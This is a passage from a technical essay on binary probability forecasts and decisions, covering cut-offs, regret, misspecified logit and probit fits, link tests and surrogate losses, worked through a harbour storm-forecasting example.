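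Horowitz and Lee (2026), in *Binary classification with the maximum score model and linear programming*, state a similar condition in terms of the unobserved error. In their model, Y is 1 when a linear index exceeds the error, and the probability that the error is below zero equals c at every x. The error's distribution can otherwise change with x in any way. The index is then positive exactly when p(x) is above c. This holds even when the error's spread varies with x, which makes an ordinary logit inconsistent.

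The index that satisfies this condition can differ between cut-offs. In the earlier example of uneven spread, the crossing points for cut-offs of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are falls of 1.6, 6 and 8.2. A linear rule can match any one of them. A logit model with one covariate has two weights to choose, so it can match any two, but not all three.

### From one cut-off to every cut-off

Each additional user adds to what the forecaster must know. In the harbour example with rises and falls, p(x) reaches 0.25 at a change of 4, 0.5 at a change of 6 and 0.75 at a change of about 7.5. A forecaster who knows only the first of these points cannot locate the other two, but does know their order if p(x) rises steadily with the size of the change. The rival's forecast works perfectly for the fisherman but never rises above 0.30, so a restaurant owner who relied on it would keep a full staff even when the chance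 of a storm was 85%.

A forecaster who knew all three pairs of crossing points could place each day's probability in one of four ranges, which is all the three users need. If the forecaster reported the middle of the range, the forecast would be within 0.125 of the true probability, and its regret on the half Brier score would be at most 0.008. With nine cut-offs, at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, the error would be at most 0.05 and the regret at most 0.00125.

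With every cut-off, the forecaster would know p(x) exactly. Write 1[p(x) > c] for a function that is 1 if p(x) is above c and 0 otherwise. Then

p(x) = ∫ 1[p(x) > c] dc, for c from 0 to 1.

For example, if p(x) is 0.85, every user whose cut-off is between 0 and 0.85 should act, and the length of that range equals p(x). Knowing the right decision for all possible users is therefore the same as knowing p(x).

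The argument for a single user therefore fails under a strictly proper score, which gives weight to every interval of cut-offs. At a change of 8, the rival's forecast of 0.30 has a log-score regret of 0.65, although the fisherman loses nothing by using it. *Robust Forecasting* (Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide, 2020) draws the same contrast between a loss that depends on one decision and quadratic or log loss.

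The true probability p(x) is the unique best forecast when the forecaster can report any function of x. If the forecaster must choose from a family of curves that leaves out p(x), the best-scoring curve will be wrong, and which curve scores best can depend on the scoring rule.

Knowing p(x) has a practical advantage even for a single user, because that user's costs may change. Suppose the price of fish rises and a lost catch costs 300 euros instead of 100. The fisherman's cut-off becomes 0.5, and he should now stay ashore only when pressure has changed by more than 6. He can find the new crossing points from p(x), but not from his old rule of staying ashore at any change above 4.

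### Comparing rules by their results

Like a Murphy curve, a decision rule's past payoffs can be calculated without knowing p(x). Two rules' payoffs differ only on days when one acts and the other doesn't. On those days, acting gains 1 − c if a storm comes and loses c if none does, so the payoff from acting minus the payoff from not acting is Y − c.

Suppose one fisherman stays ashore when pressure changes by more than 4, and another only when it changes by more than 6. Over several years their decisions differ on 100 days, and storms come on 37 of them. Sailing on those 100 days would have cost 37 × 300 = 11,100 euros, while staying ashore cost 63 × 100 = 6,300 euros, so the more cautious rule saves 4,800 euros. The cut-off of 0.25 gives the same saving, 37 − 25 = 12 units of stakes at 400 euros each.

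The same sum can rank any number of candidate rules. Horowitz and Lee write the objective of maximum score estimation as the sum of Y − c over the cases in which a rule prescribes action. Su (2020), in *Model Selection in Utility-Maximizing Binary Prediction*, shows that maximising Elliott and Lieli's version amounts to minimising the total loss from past errors, where the loss from an error can vary with x.

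Past results don't show how close the winner is to the best possible rule, because that rule depends on p(x). They are also subject to chance. If the 100 days of disagreement were independent, the standard error of the number of storms would be about 5, so the cautious rule's lead of 12 would be fairly strong but not conclusive evidence.

The risk of being misled grows with the number of rules considered. Su notes that a sufficiently flexible class can reproduce every past outcome. The chosen rule then makes no errors on the past data, so how much worse one error is than the other has no influence on the choice, and the perfect fit may reflect noise. If the data are representative, the average payoff is an unbiased estimate of the expected payoff of a rule chosen before seeing them, but it tends to overstate the expected payoff of a rule selected by searching the same data. Elliott and Lieli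 prove that, with a suitably limited class and enough data, the search does approach the best payoff available in that class.

Manski (2021), in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, raises a broader objection to judging predictions by their accuracy on a test sample. He argues that the results of such a test can't be generalized beyond it, and proposes evaluating a method by its average performance over all the samples that might have been drawn. His claim about generalizing seems too strong when the test cases are a random sample from the population of interest, since ordinary statistics can then measure the uncertainty in the result. Manski accepts that statistical analysis is possible in principle when a well-understood sampling process generates the data. His objection is stronger when the test data come from one hospital or year and the method will be used in another.

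### Costs, feedback and change

The argument for a single cut-off assumes that we know how harmful each kind of error is. Dominitz and Manski consider what happens in medicine when we don't. Suppose a treatment works equally well whether or not the patient has the disease, as when surgery always removes a tumour that may or may not be malignant. They set welfare at 1 for an untreated healthy patient, 0 for an untreated ill patient, and w, between 0 and 1, for a treated patient. The cut-off is then 1 − w, so doctors should treat when p(x) + w is above 1. Overestimating w by 0.05 therefore has the same effect on the decision as overestimating p(x) by 0.05.

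Guidelines often set one cut-off for everyone instead of estimating how much each kind of error would harm each patient. One American guideline recommends considering preventive medication for women whose predicted risk of invasive breast cancer over five years exceeds 1.66%. If patients' proper cut-offs differ, a common cut-off leads to errors even when the probabilities are right. Dominitz and Manski show that using a common cut-off t in place of a patient's proper cut-off c can increase expected loss by up to |c − t|, which happens when the patient's probability p(x) is at or very near t.

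Using the same cut-off for everyone can be worse than having no data. If two groups of equal size have proper cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.8, applying a cut-off of 0.5 to both has a maximum regret of 0.3, even when the probabilities are perfectly accurate. Treating everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, without looking at any data, has a maximum regret of 0.2. These are worst cases, so they don't show how often the common cut-off would do worse in practice.

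The argument also applies only when the action doesn't change the outcome. The fisherman can't prevent a storm by staying ashore, but a preventive drug is meant to reduce the risk of illness. Suppose illness costs 100 and the drug costs 5. In one group of patients the drug lowers the risk from 10% to 1%, which cuts the expected cost from 10 to 6. In another it lowers the risk from 20% to 19%, and the expected cost rises from 20 to 24. Doctors should give the drug to the group with the lower initial risk, so treating patients whose initial risk is above a cut-off would select the wrong ones. Doctors need two probabilities for each x, one with the drug and one without it.

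One response, which Christensen and colleagues discuss, is to redefine Y as 1 if the patient would do at least as well with treatment as without it. But nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, so even unlimited data may leave a range of possible values for the probability that the new Y is 1.

The remaining assumption is that the past resembles the future. Elliott and Lieli's theory allows outcomes to be related from one day to the next, as when storms come in clusters, but requires the process generating them to be stable. A change in p(x) matters to a single user only if it moves a crossing point. If the chance of a storm rose by 0.05 in all conditions, the fisherman's crossing points would move from changes of 4 to changes of about 3.5. His old rule would be wrong only on days with changes between about 3.5 and 4, and would cost him at most 20 euros on each.

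Even if p(x) stays the same, some kinds of days may become more common. A rule with all the right crossing points still makes the best decision at every x, but the change can reverse the ranking of two imperfect rules that make mistakes in different conditions. Changing the stakes from case to case can have the same effect. Elliott and Lieli find that, with enough data, these frequencies and stakes matter to the choice of rule only if no rule in the class makes all the right decisions.

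### Deciding from bounds

Sometimes a forecaster knows only that p(x) lies between two bounds. Suppose the harbour log shows that storms come on 8% of days and that pressure changes by more than 4 on 20% of days, but not how often the two coincide. Even if every storm came after a large change, the chance of a storm on such days would be 0.08/0.20, or 0.4, so the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 0.4. These bounds are enough to settle the restaurant owner's decision, because the whole range is below 0.75, but not the fisherman's, because his cut-off lies inside the range.

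Even with unlimited data on people's past behaviour, a forecaster may still only be able to put bounds on a probability. Christensen and colleagues study yes-or-no choices that depend on each person's own tendency and previous choice. If each person is observed only twice, many combinations of these influences fit the data equally well but give different probabilities for the next choice. In their worked example, the probability that someone whose last choice was "no" will next choose "yes" lies between 0.2997 and 0.6803. The same method can allow for a possible change in the process by including every probability the forecaster considers plausible after the change.

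When the cut-off falls between the bounds, the right action depends on how the user deals with the uncertainty. Suppose the fisherman knows that the chance of a storm is between 0.10 and 0.35. The expected cost of staying ashore is highest, at 90 euros, when the probability is 0.10, and the expected cost of sailing is highest, at 105 euros, when it is 0.35. If he wants to minimise the largest expected cost, he should stay ashore.

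But some of that cost is unavoidable. At a probability of 0.10, staying ashore costs 60 euros more than sailing. At 0.35, sailing costs 40 euros more than staying ashore. To minimise his maximum regret, he should therefore sail. In general, this criterion recommends acting (here, staying ashore) when the midpoint of the bounds is above the cut-off. His midpoint is 0.225, just below the cut-off of 0.25. Christensen and colleagues show that the two criteria always agree when both errors are equally bad.

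The midpoint also minimises maximum regret on the Brier score, so a forecaster who publishes it leads every user to the decision they would reach by minimising maximum regret themselves. Doing the same with the log score gives a lower forecast, 0.216 in this example, because the log score gives more weight to differences between low probabilities. A user with a cut-off of 0.22 would therefore act if given the midpoint but not if given the log-score forecast.

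Manski shows that randomising can lower the maximum regret further. If the fisherman stays ashore with probability 0.4 and sails otherwise, his expected regret is 24 euros at either bound, compared with a maximum of 40 if he always sails. This strategy is easier to accept for a fleet, which could keep 40% of its boats in port, than for one fisherman whose safety depends on a random draw.

Horowitz and Lee consider a case in which even bounds on the probability may be unavailable. Suppose the log shows that the risk is below the cut-off after a fall of 2 and above it after a fall of 6, with no records for other falls. Under a linear rule, the risk could then cross the cut-off anywhere between 2 and 6, so the decision is clear for a fall of 7 but not for a fall of 4. With several covariates, Horowitz and Lee find the lowest and highest values of the index that fit the observed signs. The rule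 is to act if both are positive and not to act if both are negative.

If zero lies between them, Horowitz and Lee recommend postponing the decision, as long as the maximum regret from waiting is no larger than the regret from either mistake. An employer, for example, could ask a job candidate for more information before deciding on an interview. If waiting is impossible, the employer can randomise. When overlooking a deserving candidate is three times as bad as holding an unnecessary interview, the best probability of an invitation is 3/4. This probability depends only on how bad the two mistakes are relative to each other, whereas Manski's also depends on the distances from the cut-off to the bounds. The sign of the index shows which side of the cut-off p(x) is on, but not how far away it is.

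## What a logit or probit fit converges to when the model is wrong

A logit or probit fit estimates the whole curve p(x), even when the user needs only the points where it crosses a cut-off. If no curve in the model equals p(x), the estimate converges to a different curve as the data grow. That curve depends on the likelihood and on how often each value of x occurs, but not on the user's cut-off.

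### The limiting fit

White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, showed that under fairly general conditions the maximum-likelihood estimate converges even when the assumed model is wrong. It converges to the member of the model family with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution. White credits Huber with earlier conditions for convergence and Berk with mentioning the Kullback–Leibler interpretation in passing.

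If no weights make the model's forecast q(x) equal to the true probability p(x), the fit converges to the curve in the model with the smallest average Kullback–Leibler divergence between p(x) and q(x). As the records grow, the log-likelihood per day converges to the average expected log score. On a day with covariates x, the expected score falls short of the best possible score by the divergence between p(x) and q(x). The best possible score doesn't depend on the model's weights, so in the limit, maximizing the likelihood minimizes the average divergence over all days. Common values of x therefore count for more than rare ones.

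Hjort (1990), in *Estimating the logistic regression equation when the model is incorrect*, works this out for the logit and calls the limit the "least false" parameter value. The same reasoning applies to the probit. Chang, Park and Yan (2026), in *Slope Consistency of Quasi-Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Binary Choice Models*, state that the limit, if it exists, is unique when the logarithms of the link and of one minus the link are both strictly concave. The logistic and normal curves meet this condition. For the logit, *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) notes that the limit exists unless some weighted sum of the covariates perfectly separates the two outcomes. If a barometer rule never failed, for example, the likelihood would keep rising as the weights grew, so no finite weights would maximize it.

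Hjort points out that if two laboratories study the same p(x) but sample x differently, their estimates will converge to different parameter values. Several estimators that all converge to the true parameters when the logit model is right can also converge to different limits when it is wrong. Bayesian estimates, however, converge to the same limit as maximum likelihood for any prior with a finite mean.

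### What logit and probit match

At the limiting fit, no small change in the weights improves the expected log score, so its derivatives are zero. For an index z = β₀ + β₁x and a link G with slope g, this gives two conditions, in which E is an average over days:

E{ w(z) [p(x) − G(z)] } = 0,

E{ w(z) [p(x) − G(z)] x } = 0,

where w(z) = g(z) / (G(z)[1 − G(z)]). Each further covariate adds a condition like the second.

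The slope of the logistic curve is G(z)[1 − G(z)], so w(z) is 1 everywhere. The first condition then makes the average forecast equal the share of stormy days. The two conditions together make the covariance between the forecast and x equal the covariance between Y and x. The limiting logit reproduces these summaries of the data even if its curve has the wrong shape.

The probit weights the errors differently. Its weight w(z) is 1.60 at an index of 0, 2.43 at ±2, and 3.29 at ±3. An error of one percentage point therefore counts about twice as much when the predicted probability is almost 0 or 1 as when it is 0.5. In general, a misspecified probit does not exactly match the mean of Y or its covariance with x.

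The cut-off c appears in neither set of conditions, so the fisherman and the restaurant owner get the same weights from the same records, even though they need to know about different parts of the curve.

Matching the covariance does help in estimating average effects. If a covariate is normally distributed and independent of the others, its covariance with Y equals its variance times the average slope of the probability in that covariate. The limiting logit therefore gets this average effect right whatever the true link. Cramer (2005), in *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model*, found much the same by simulation. With two normal covariates and 3,000 observations, he replaced the logistic error with one that took only two values. The average estimated weight on the first covariate fell from 1.005 to 0.835, but the average effect fell only from 0.128 to 0.121.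 The true average effect with the two-valued error is also 0.121, so the logit estimated it accurately, although Cramer describes the change as a slight reduction in an extreme case.

### A wrong link at four barometer readings

Suppose x is now the fall in pressure at the harbour, in hectopascals, measured from its average, and takes the values −3, −1, 1 and 3 equally often. The chance of a storm is 0.08, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.92 respectively. This chance rises with x, so a linear index ranks the days correctly. A logit or probit model is wrong only in the shape of its curve, because the true probability jumps between −1 and 1 and barely changes on either side.

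The readings and probabilities are symmetric, so the limiting intercept is zero. A logit curve then needs the log-odds at x = 3 to be three times those at x = 1, but the true values are 2.44 and 2.20. Writing Λ for the logistic curve, the second condition reduces to

[0.90 − Λ(β₁)] + 3[0.92 − Λ(3β₁)] = 0.

The solution is β₁ = 1.134. The fitted probability is 0.143 too low at x = 1 and 0.048 too high at x = 3. These errors balance because the condition multiplies the second one by 3.

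For the probit, the two terms also have weights w of about 1.67 and 2.27, and the slope is 0.596. The extra weight at x = 3 brings the probit slightly closer to the truth there but makes the fit worse at x = 1.

| x | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Limiting logit | 0.032 | 0.243 | 0.757 | 0.968 |
| Limiting probit | 0.037 | 0.276 | 0.724 | 0.963 |

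At x = 1, the logit gives 0.757 when the true probability is 0.90, the same error as in the earlier regret example. A user with a cut-off of 0.80 therefore fails to act on a quarter of all days when they should, for an average regret of 0.25 × 0.10, or 0.025. A user with a cut-off of 0.95 should never act, since p(x) never exceeds 0.92. But the logit gives 0.968 at x = 3, so this user acts there, for an average regret of 0.25 × 0.03, or 0.0075. Both users make the same mistakes with the probit.

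The fisherman and the restaurant owner do well with the logit and badly with the probit. At x = −1, the logit gives 0.243, just below the fisherman's cut-off of 0.25, so he rightly sails. The probit gives 0.276, so he stays ashore, although the chance of a storm is only 10%. On such a day, staying ashore costs him 90 euros on average, while sailing would cost 30. Since a quarter of days are like this, using the probit costs him an extra 15 euros a day on average. The restaurant owner makes the mirror-image mistake at x = 1. For both, the probit's average regret is 0.0375 per unit of stakes. The logit was also wrong, by 0.143 at both readings, but by luck its estimates fell on the right side of their cut-offs.

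Both models still rank the four readings correctly, so only the probabilities are wrong. The user with a cut-off of 0.80 could make every decision correctly by acting whenever the logit forecast exceeded 0.70, but would need some way of finding that new cut-off. With several covariates, a wrong link can also distort the weights relative to each other, and then the ranking may be wrong too. Chang and colleagues give conditions under which the relative weights remain correct.

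The example also shows why Hjort's two laboratories would disagree. If readings of −1 and 1 were nine times as common as readings of −3 and 3, the limiting logit would have a slope of 1.94 and give 0.874 at x = 1. The user with a cut-off of 0.80 would now act correctly, although the chance of a storm at each reading would not have changed.

Collecting more data of the same kind makes the model more likely to lead this user to the wrong decision. In the original example, the estimated probability at x = 1 varies around 0.757 from sample to sample. By the usual large-sample approximation, it exceeds 0.80 in about a quarter of samples of 100 days, about 2% of samples of 1,000 days, and almost no samples of 10,000 days.

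The usual standard errors are also wrong, because they are valid only if outcomes vary around the forecasts as the model implies. At x = 3, calm days are more than twice as common as the logit predicts. With 1,000 days, the usual standard error for the slope is about 0.066, while the correct one is about 0.086. White and Hjort both provide formulas that remain valid under misspecification, often called "sandwich" standard errors. These correctly measure the uncertainty about the limiting fit, but using them doesn't bring that fit closer to p(x).

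### Why the best likelihood need not give the best decisions

In the four-reading example, the limiting logit has an average log score of −0.349. Raising its slope to 1.5 lowers the score to −0.361 but raises the forecast at x = 1 to 0.818, so the user with a cut-off of 0.80 now makes every decision correctly. The user with a cut-off of 0.95 needs a lower slope. A slope of 0.95 lowers the score to −0.353 but brings the forecast at x = 3 down to 0.945, which is below the cut-off. Each of these users would be better off with a logit that has a lower likelihood than the limiting one.

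A single curve can even lead both users to the correct decision everywhere. With an intercept of 1 and a slope of 0.6, it forecasts 0.832 at x = 1 and 0.943 at x = 3. But it also forecasts 0.31 at x = −3 and 0.60 at x = −1, where the true chances of a storm are 0.08 and 0.10. The fisherman would therefore never sail, and would lose an average of 32 euros a day. The average log score falls to −0.484.

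Maximum likelihood does not select that curve because the log score includes the losses of users at every cut-off. At x = 1, the limiting logit leads users with cut-offs from 0.757 up to 0.90 to the wrong decision, and at x = 3 it does the same for those with cut-offs from 0.92 up to 0.968. A steeper curve would help some of the first group but mislead more of the second. Maximum likelihood trades off these errors by weighting each cut-off c by 1/[c(1 − c)] and each reading by its frequency. A user whose cut-off is 0.80 has no reason to accept that trade-off. Elliott and colleagues therefore argue that choosing a scoring rule for estimation implicitly favours some decision makers over others.

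The same problem arises in choosing between models. The limiting probit has an average log score of −0.359, about 0.01 below the logit's. Over 1,000 days the log-likelihoods would differ by about 10, so an analyst comparing the two models would usually choose the logit. That is the better choice for the fisherman and the restaurant owner. But a user with a cut-off of 0.965 would do better with the probit, because its forecast at x = 3 is 0.963 and they would not act on it.

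### Testing the link

An analyst can check for signs that the link is wrong before relying on the predicted probabilities. *Goodness of Link Tests for Generalized Linear Models* (Pregibon, 1980) proposed placing the assumed link in a larger family of curves and testing whether another member of the family fits better. Stata's *linktest* command uses a simpler version from Pregibon's unpublished 1979 thesis. It fits the model, computes the index for each observation, then refits the model using only the index and its square. If the original model is right, the square should improve the fit no more than chance would. Stata's manual applies the test to a logit that predicts whether each of 74 cars is foreign-made from its mileage and weight. The coefficient on the square is −0.156 with a standard error of 0.157, so the logit passes, although 74 cars are too few to reveal much.

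This test can miss a serious error even with unlimited data. In the four-reading example, the logit is too low at x = 1 and too high by the same amount at x = −1. The squared index is equal at these two readings, so the errors cancel. They also cancel at −3 and 3, so the limiting coefficient on the square is exactly zero. The test would still reject the model about 18% of the time in large samples because the usual standard errors are too small, but more data wouldn't raise that percentage. The squared term is sensitive to lopsided curves, such as the complementary log-log, but the curve in this example is wrong in the same way at both ends.

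Thérèse Stukel's 1988 test adds one squared term for positive values of the index and another for negative values, so it can detect tails that are too long or too short even when both are wrong in the same way. A few hundred days of records would usually be enough for the test to reject the logit in the harbour example.

Smaller differences between links are much harder to detect. Hosmer et al. (1997) simulated data from five alternatives to the logistic curve and applied nine tests. With 100 observations, Stukel's test detected a probit-like curve 4% of the time, no better than its false-alarm rate, and a complementary log-log curve 9% of the time. With 500 observations, the figures were 39% and 43%, the highest of any test. According to Hosmer et al., power was low because these curves differ from the logit mainly in the tails, where there are few observations.

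The 39% for the probit is probably too high. The logit and probit curves never differ by more than about 0.01 once their scales are matched, and so small a difference is hard to detect with 500 observations. Ebrahim, Khattab and El-Kotory (2026), in *A modified Hosmer–Lemeshow goodness-of-fit test for asymmetric links*, tried a modified version of Stukel's test on 1,000 observations with a similar spread of covariates. It detected a probit 8% of the time, a log-log curve 54% and a complementary log-log curve 73%. When only about one outcome in ten was positive, the detection rate for the complementary log-log curve fell to 6%, because that curve is almost the same as the logit at low probabilities.

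Comparing the two models' fit directly is no easier. Giles (2016), in *Choosing Between the Logit and Probit Models*, reviews simulations by Chen and Tsurumi, who used five criteria to choose between logit and probit. None worked well when the two outcomes were about equally common. With unbalanced data, two worked well, but only with samples of about 1,000 or more.

When a link test rejects a model, the cause may be something other than the link. With a single covariate, adding the square of the index is equivalent to adding x², so the test can't distinguish a wrong link from a missing squared term. The modified Stukel test had the same problem. In the balanced simulations with 1,000 observations, it rejected 98% of models that had the right link but omitted a squared term, a higher rate than for any of the wrong links. According to Stata's manual, users often respond to a rejection by changing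 the covariates, and with a logit they have few alternatives. Its writers recall only one dataset in which switching to a probit solved the problem.

Bad records can also make a test reject a correct model. Ebrahim and his co-authors took a correct logit model with 1,000 observations and multiplied one covariate value by −4. This error raised the false-alarm rate of Stukel's original test from about 5% to 37%, while the rate for the older Hosmer–Lemeshow test stayed at 5%. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test sorts observations by predicted probability, divides them into usually ten groups, and compares the predicted and observed number of events in each, so one extreme value has little influence. But it is worse at detecting a wrong link, and in the same balanced simulations it detected the complementary log-log curve only about 40% of the time.

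Tests based on the index or the predicted probability can also miss errors in the index itself. If two groups of patients have the same predicted probability, but one has a higher risk than predicted and the other a lower risk, the errors may cancel. Ebrahim, Hussein and El-Kotory (2026), in *Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?*, found such a problem in records of 8,873 hospital patients. The risk of death was high at both very low and very high values of blood pressure and of breathing rate, but the logit used linear terms for both variables. They repeatedly fitted the model to part of the data and checked it on the rest. A test based on predicted risk accepted the model in nearly every split, while their own test, which looks for errors across pairs of covariates, rejected it every time.

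No link test uses the cut-off, so users can't tell from a rejection whether their decisions will suffer. In the four-reading example, Stukel's test would soon reject the logit, but a user with a cut-off of 0.5 would never make a wrong decision by following the logit. Cramer reports that a logit clearly contradicted by data on bank loans still classified new loans almost as well as a more suitable model. Passing a test doesn't guarantee good decisions either. In a sample of 1,000, an analyst could easily fail to distinguish a logit from a probit, even though the choice between them can reverse decisions at very low cut-offs.

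## How much harm a wrong likelihood can do

A misspecified logit or probit model can still lead to the right decision in every case, but it can also be wrong in nine cases out of ten where a simple linear rule would be wrong in only one. How well it does depends mainly on how the covariates are distributed and on whether the model allows a rule that makes the right decisions.

### When the relative weights survive

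Suppose Y is 1 when an index V, a weighted sum of the covariates plus an intercept, exceeds an unobserved error. The analyst puts the right covariates in the index but assumes the wrong distribution for the error, and so the wrong link. In 1983 Paul Ruud gave conditions under which maximum likelihood still recovers the slopes up to a common factor. A few years later Li and Duan, in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, extended the idea to outcomes of any kind and to an arbitrary true link.

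One condition is index dependence, which means that the error's distribution may change with the covariates only through V, so p(x) depends on V alone. It fails if, among days with the same V, the error varies more in winter than in summer. The other condition is that conditional expectations are linear, meaning that the average of each covariate among days with the same V is a straight-line function of V.

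To see why these conditions are enough, try a fitted index of the form kV + r, which has the right relative weights. The error in the fitted probability, including the factor w from the earlier conditions for a maximum, then depends only on V. Call it e(V). Maximum likelihood requires the average of e(V) to be zero, and also the average of e(V) times each covariate. Because e depends only on V, one can replace each covariate by its average given V, which is aV + b for some numbers a and b. Every condition then follows from just two:

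E{e(V)} = 0 and E{e(V)V} = 0.

With 20 covariates, 21 equations reduce to two, and there are two unknowns, k and r, to solve them.

Ruud assumed that a suitable solution existed. Li and Duan added a condition that guaranteed a solution, but not that k was positive. If k were zero, the fitted model would show no effect of any covariate, and if it were negative, every effect would have the wrong sign. Chang and colleagues completed the proof in 2026. They show that for each k of zero or more, exactly one r satisfies the first equation. With that r, the left side of the second equation is positive at k = 0, because V is higher on average when Y is 1. It is negative for some large k, where the fitted curve is too steep, so it equals zero at some positive k in between. The fitted slopes converge to k times the true ones, so an analyst can still use sandwich standard errors to test whether two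 covariates have equal weights or whether one has no weight.

The linearity condition holds when the covariates have an elliptical distribution, such as the multivariate normal or t. With two covariates, the density is then constant along ellipses with the same centre and shape. Days with the same V lie on a straight line across these ellipses. The chords where the line crosses the ellipses all have the same midpoint, which is the average of the covariates for those days. As V changes, the midpoint moves along a straight line through the centre. For example, if two covariates have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5, and V is 2x₁ + x₂, their averages given V are 0.36V and 0.29V.

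Few real datasets meet this condition exactly. Yes-or-no covariates such as sex aren't elliptical, and neither is a covariate together with its own square. Chang and colleagues mention a remedy from Ruud's later work, which weights the observations so that the covariates look normal. This requires estimating the joint density of the covariates, which is hard when there are many.

This example shows what can happen without linearity. Let x₁ be the fall in pressure at the harbour and x₂ the rise in wind speed, each measured from its average in convenient units. The chance of a storm is 0.9 when x₁ + x₂ is positive and 0.1 when it is negative.

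| Readings (x₁, x₂) | Share of days | True probability | Limiting logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 25% | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| (1, 2) | 21% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| (−1, 1.2) | 4% | 0.90 | 0.44 |

The other half of the days have the same readings with both signs reversed, and their probabilities are one minus those in the table. The average of x₁ is −1 when the index is 0.2, and 1 when the index is 1 or 3, so it isn't a linear function of the index. The limiting logit gives the two readings weights of 1.28 and 0.86 instead of equal weights. A user with a cut-off of 0.5 therefore makes the wrong decision on the 8% of days when the readings have opposite signs, and loses 0.4 per unit of stakes on each of those days.

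For ordinary linear regression, though not for the logit, Duan and Li (1991) derived a limit in *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression* on how far the estimated direction can differ from the true one when conditional expectations aren't linear. Choosing covariates by their fitted weights is also risky. Kubkowski and Mielniczuk (2016) give conditions under which the limiting logit gives non-zero weights only to covariates in the true index. They show that without such conditions, the set of covariates with non-zero weights can have any relationship to the set in the true index.

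### A correct ranking with a misplaced cut

Even when the estimated slopes stay proportional to the true ones, the intercept may not. Chang and colleagues show that it converges to k times the true intercept plus the shift r. The fitted index still ranks the days correctly, but it crosses zero in the wrong place unless r is zero.

With one covariate, index dependence and linearity hold automatically, so the shift is easy to isolate. Take four equally common barometer readings again, but let the chance of a storm be 0.32, 0.34, 0.90 and 0.92 at x = −3, −1, 1 and 3. The probability passes 0.5 between −1 and 1. The limiting logit has an index of 0.71 + 0.63x, which is zero at x = −1.13. It gives a 52% chance of a storm at x = −1, where the true chance is 34%. A user with a cut-off of 0.5 therefore acts wrongly on a quarter of all days, for an average regret of 0.04. (The theorem assumes that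 at least one covariate is continuous, but four readings make the arithmetic easier.)

As in the earlier four-reading example, changing the forecast cut-off, here to 0.6, would make every decision correct. Chang and colleagues note that analysts can estimate the intercept separately once they know the slopes up to scale.

Under somewhat stronger assumptions, maximizing a misspecified likelihood still gives the correct boundary. In *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examine when an analyst can replace the maximum-score criterion, which counts correct signs, with a smooth one such as the logit or probit likelihood. They assume that p(x) is above 0.5 exactly when a linear index is positive, that p(x) depends on the covariates only through this index, and that conditional expectations are linear. The smooth criterion then has a single maximum,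 where the weights are a positive multiple of the true ones.

Their main results are for covariates centred on zero and a model without an intercept. They write that these restrictions can be relaxed. However, an intercept estimated from the likelihood may shift, as it does in the barometer example, where a logit without an intercept would make every decision correctly at a cut-off of 0.5. But dropping the intercept requires knowing that the crossing point is at zero, and with a single covariate that point is all the user wants to know.

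Where the conditions hold, the smooth criterion is much more precise. Liu and colleagues simulated two normal covariates and measured the error in the estimated direction of the weights. Going from 250 observations to 1,000 halved the logit's root mean squared error, from 0.202 to 0.101, but reduced maximum score's only from 0.373 to 0.242. The simulated errors were logistic, however, so these figures measure how much precision is lost by avoiding the likelihood when the logit is correct. They don't test the logit's performance under misspecification.

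### Models flexible enough to find the best rule

Machine-learning researchers would like to minimise the number of wrong predictions, but that is often computationally infeasible with many covariates, so they minimise a "surrogate loss" that is easier to handle. Let f be the index and let y be 1 or −1. The logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−yf)), which is minus the log score of a logit. The hinge loss, used by support vector machines, is 1 − yf when that is positive and zero otherwise.

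A surrogate loss is classification-calibrated if minimising it at a single x, with f free to take any value, always gives f the right sign. The logistic loss is calibrated because the best f is the log-odds of p(x), which is positive exactly when p(x) exceeds 0.5. Tong Zhang in 2004 and Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe in 2006 developed the theory. A convex loss is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero with a negative slope there, and most common losses meet this condition.

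They also proved inequalities that limit how many extra wrong predictions a given excess of surrogate loss can cause. A similar limit for the log score covers every cut-off. If a wrong forecast q misleads a user, the cut-off lies between p and q, so the regret is at most |p − q|. By a standard inequality, the square of this gap is at most half the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Averaging over days gives

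average regret ≤ √(D/2),

where D is the average log score lost by comparison with the true probabilities. A forecast that falls short by only 0.0002 can't cost any user more than 0.01 per unit of stakes. In the symmetric four-reading example of the previous section, D is 0.047 and the limit is 0.15. The largest average regret for any cut-off is actually about 0.036.

If a model becomes flexible enough as the data grow, D approaches zero and so does the harm to every user. With a fixed, misspecified model, D stays above zero and calibration guarantees little. Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012) object in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* that the theory covers only models rich enough to contain the best possible predictor, or data that a line can separate without error. Few applications with a linear index meet either requirement.

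A model may fail to be "rich enough" even if it can express the best decision rule. Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov (2026), in *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning*, prove that a calibrated loss leads to the best possible decisions if and only if the permitted rules include a best one. But their result lets f take any values that produce a permitted rule, whereas an ordinary logit also requires f to be a straight line. In the example with the shifted intercept, the best rule at a cut-off of 0.5 is to act when x is above zero. The logit misses this rule even though the rule is linear.

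### When no permitted rule is best

Sometimes a rule must be simple, fair or easy to explain, whatever p(x) looks like. A harbour authority might insist on a rule of the form "close the harbour if pressure has fallen by at least a set amount". Suppose that pressure rises on 20% of days, with a 0.9 chance of a storm; holds steady on 60%, with a 0.35 chance; and falls on 20%, with a 0.9 chance. With a cut-off of 0.5, the authority should close the harbour after a rise or a fall but not on steady days, and no rule of this form does that.

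The table gives the average regret of each of the four remaining rules. It also gives the smallest shortfall in hinge loss and in log score, relative to an unrestricted f, that any f producing the rule can achieve.

| Close the harbour | Average regret | Hinge loss | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.147 |
| After a fall | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.074 |
| Unless pressure rises | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.101 |
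| Always | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.027 |

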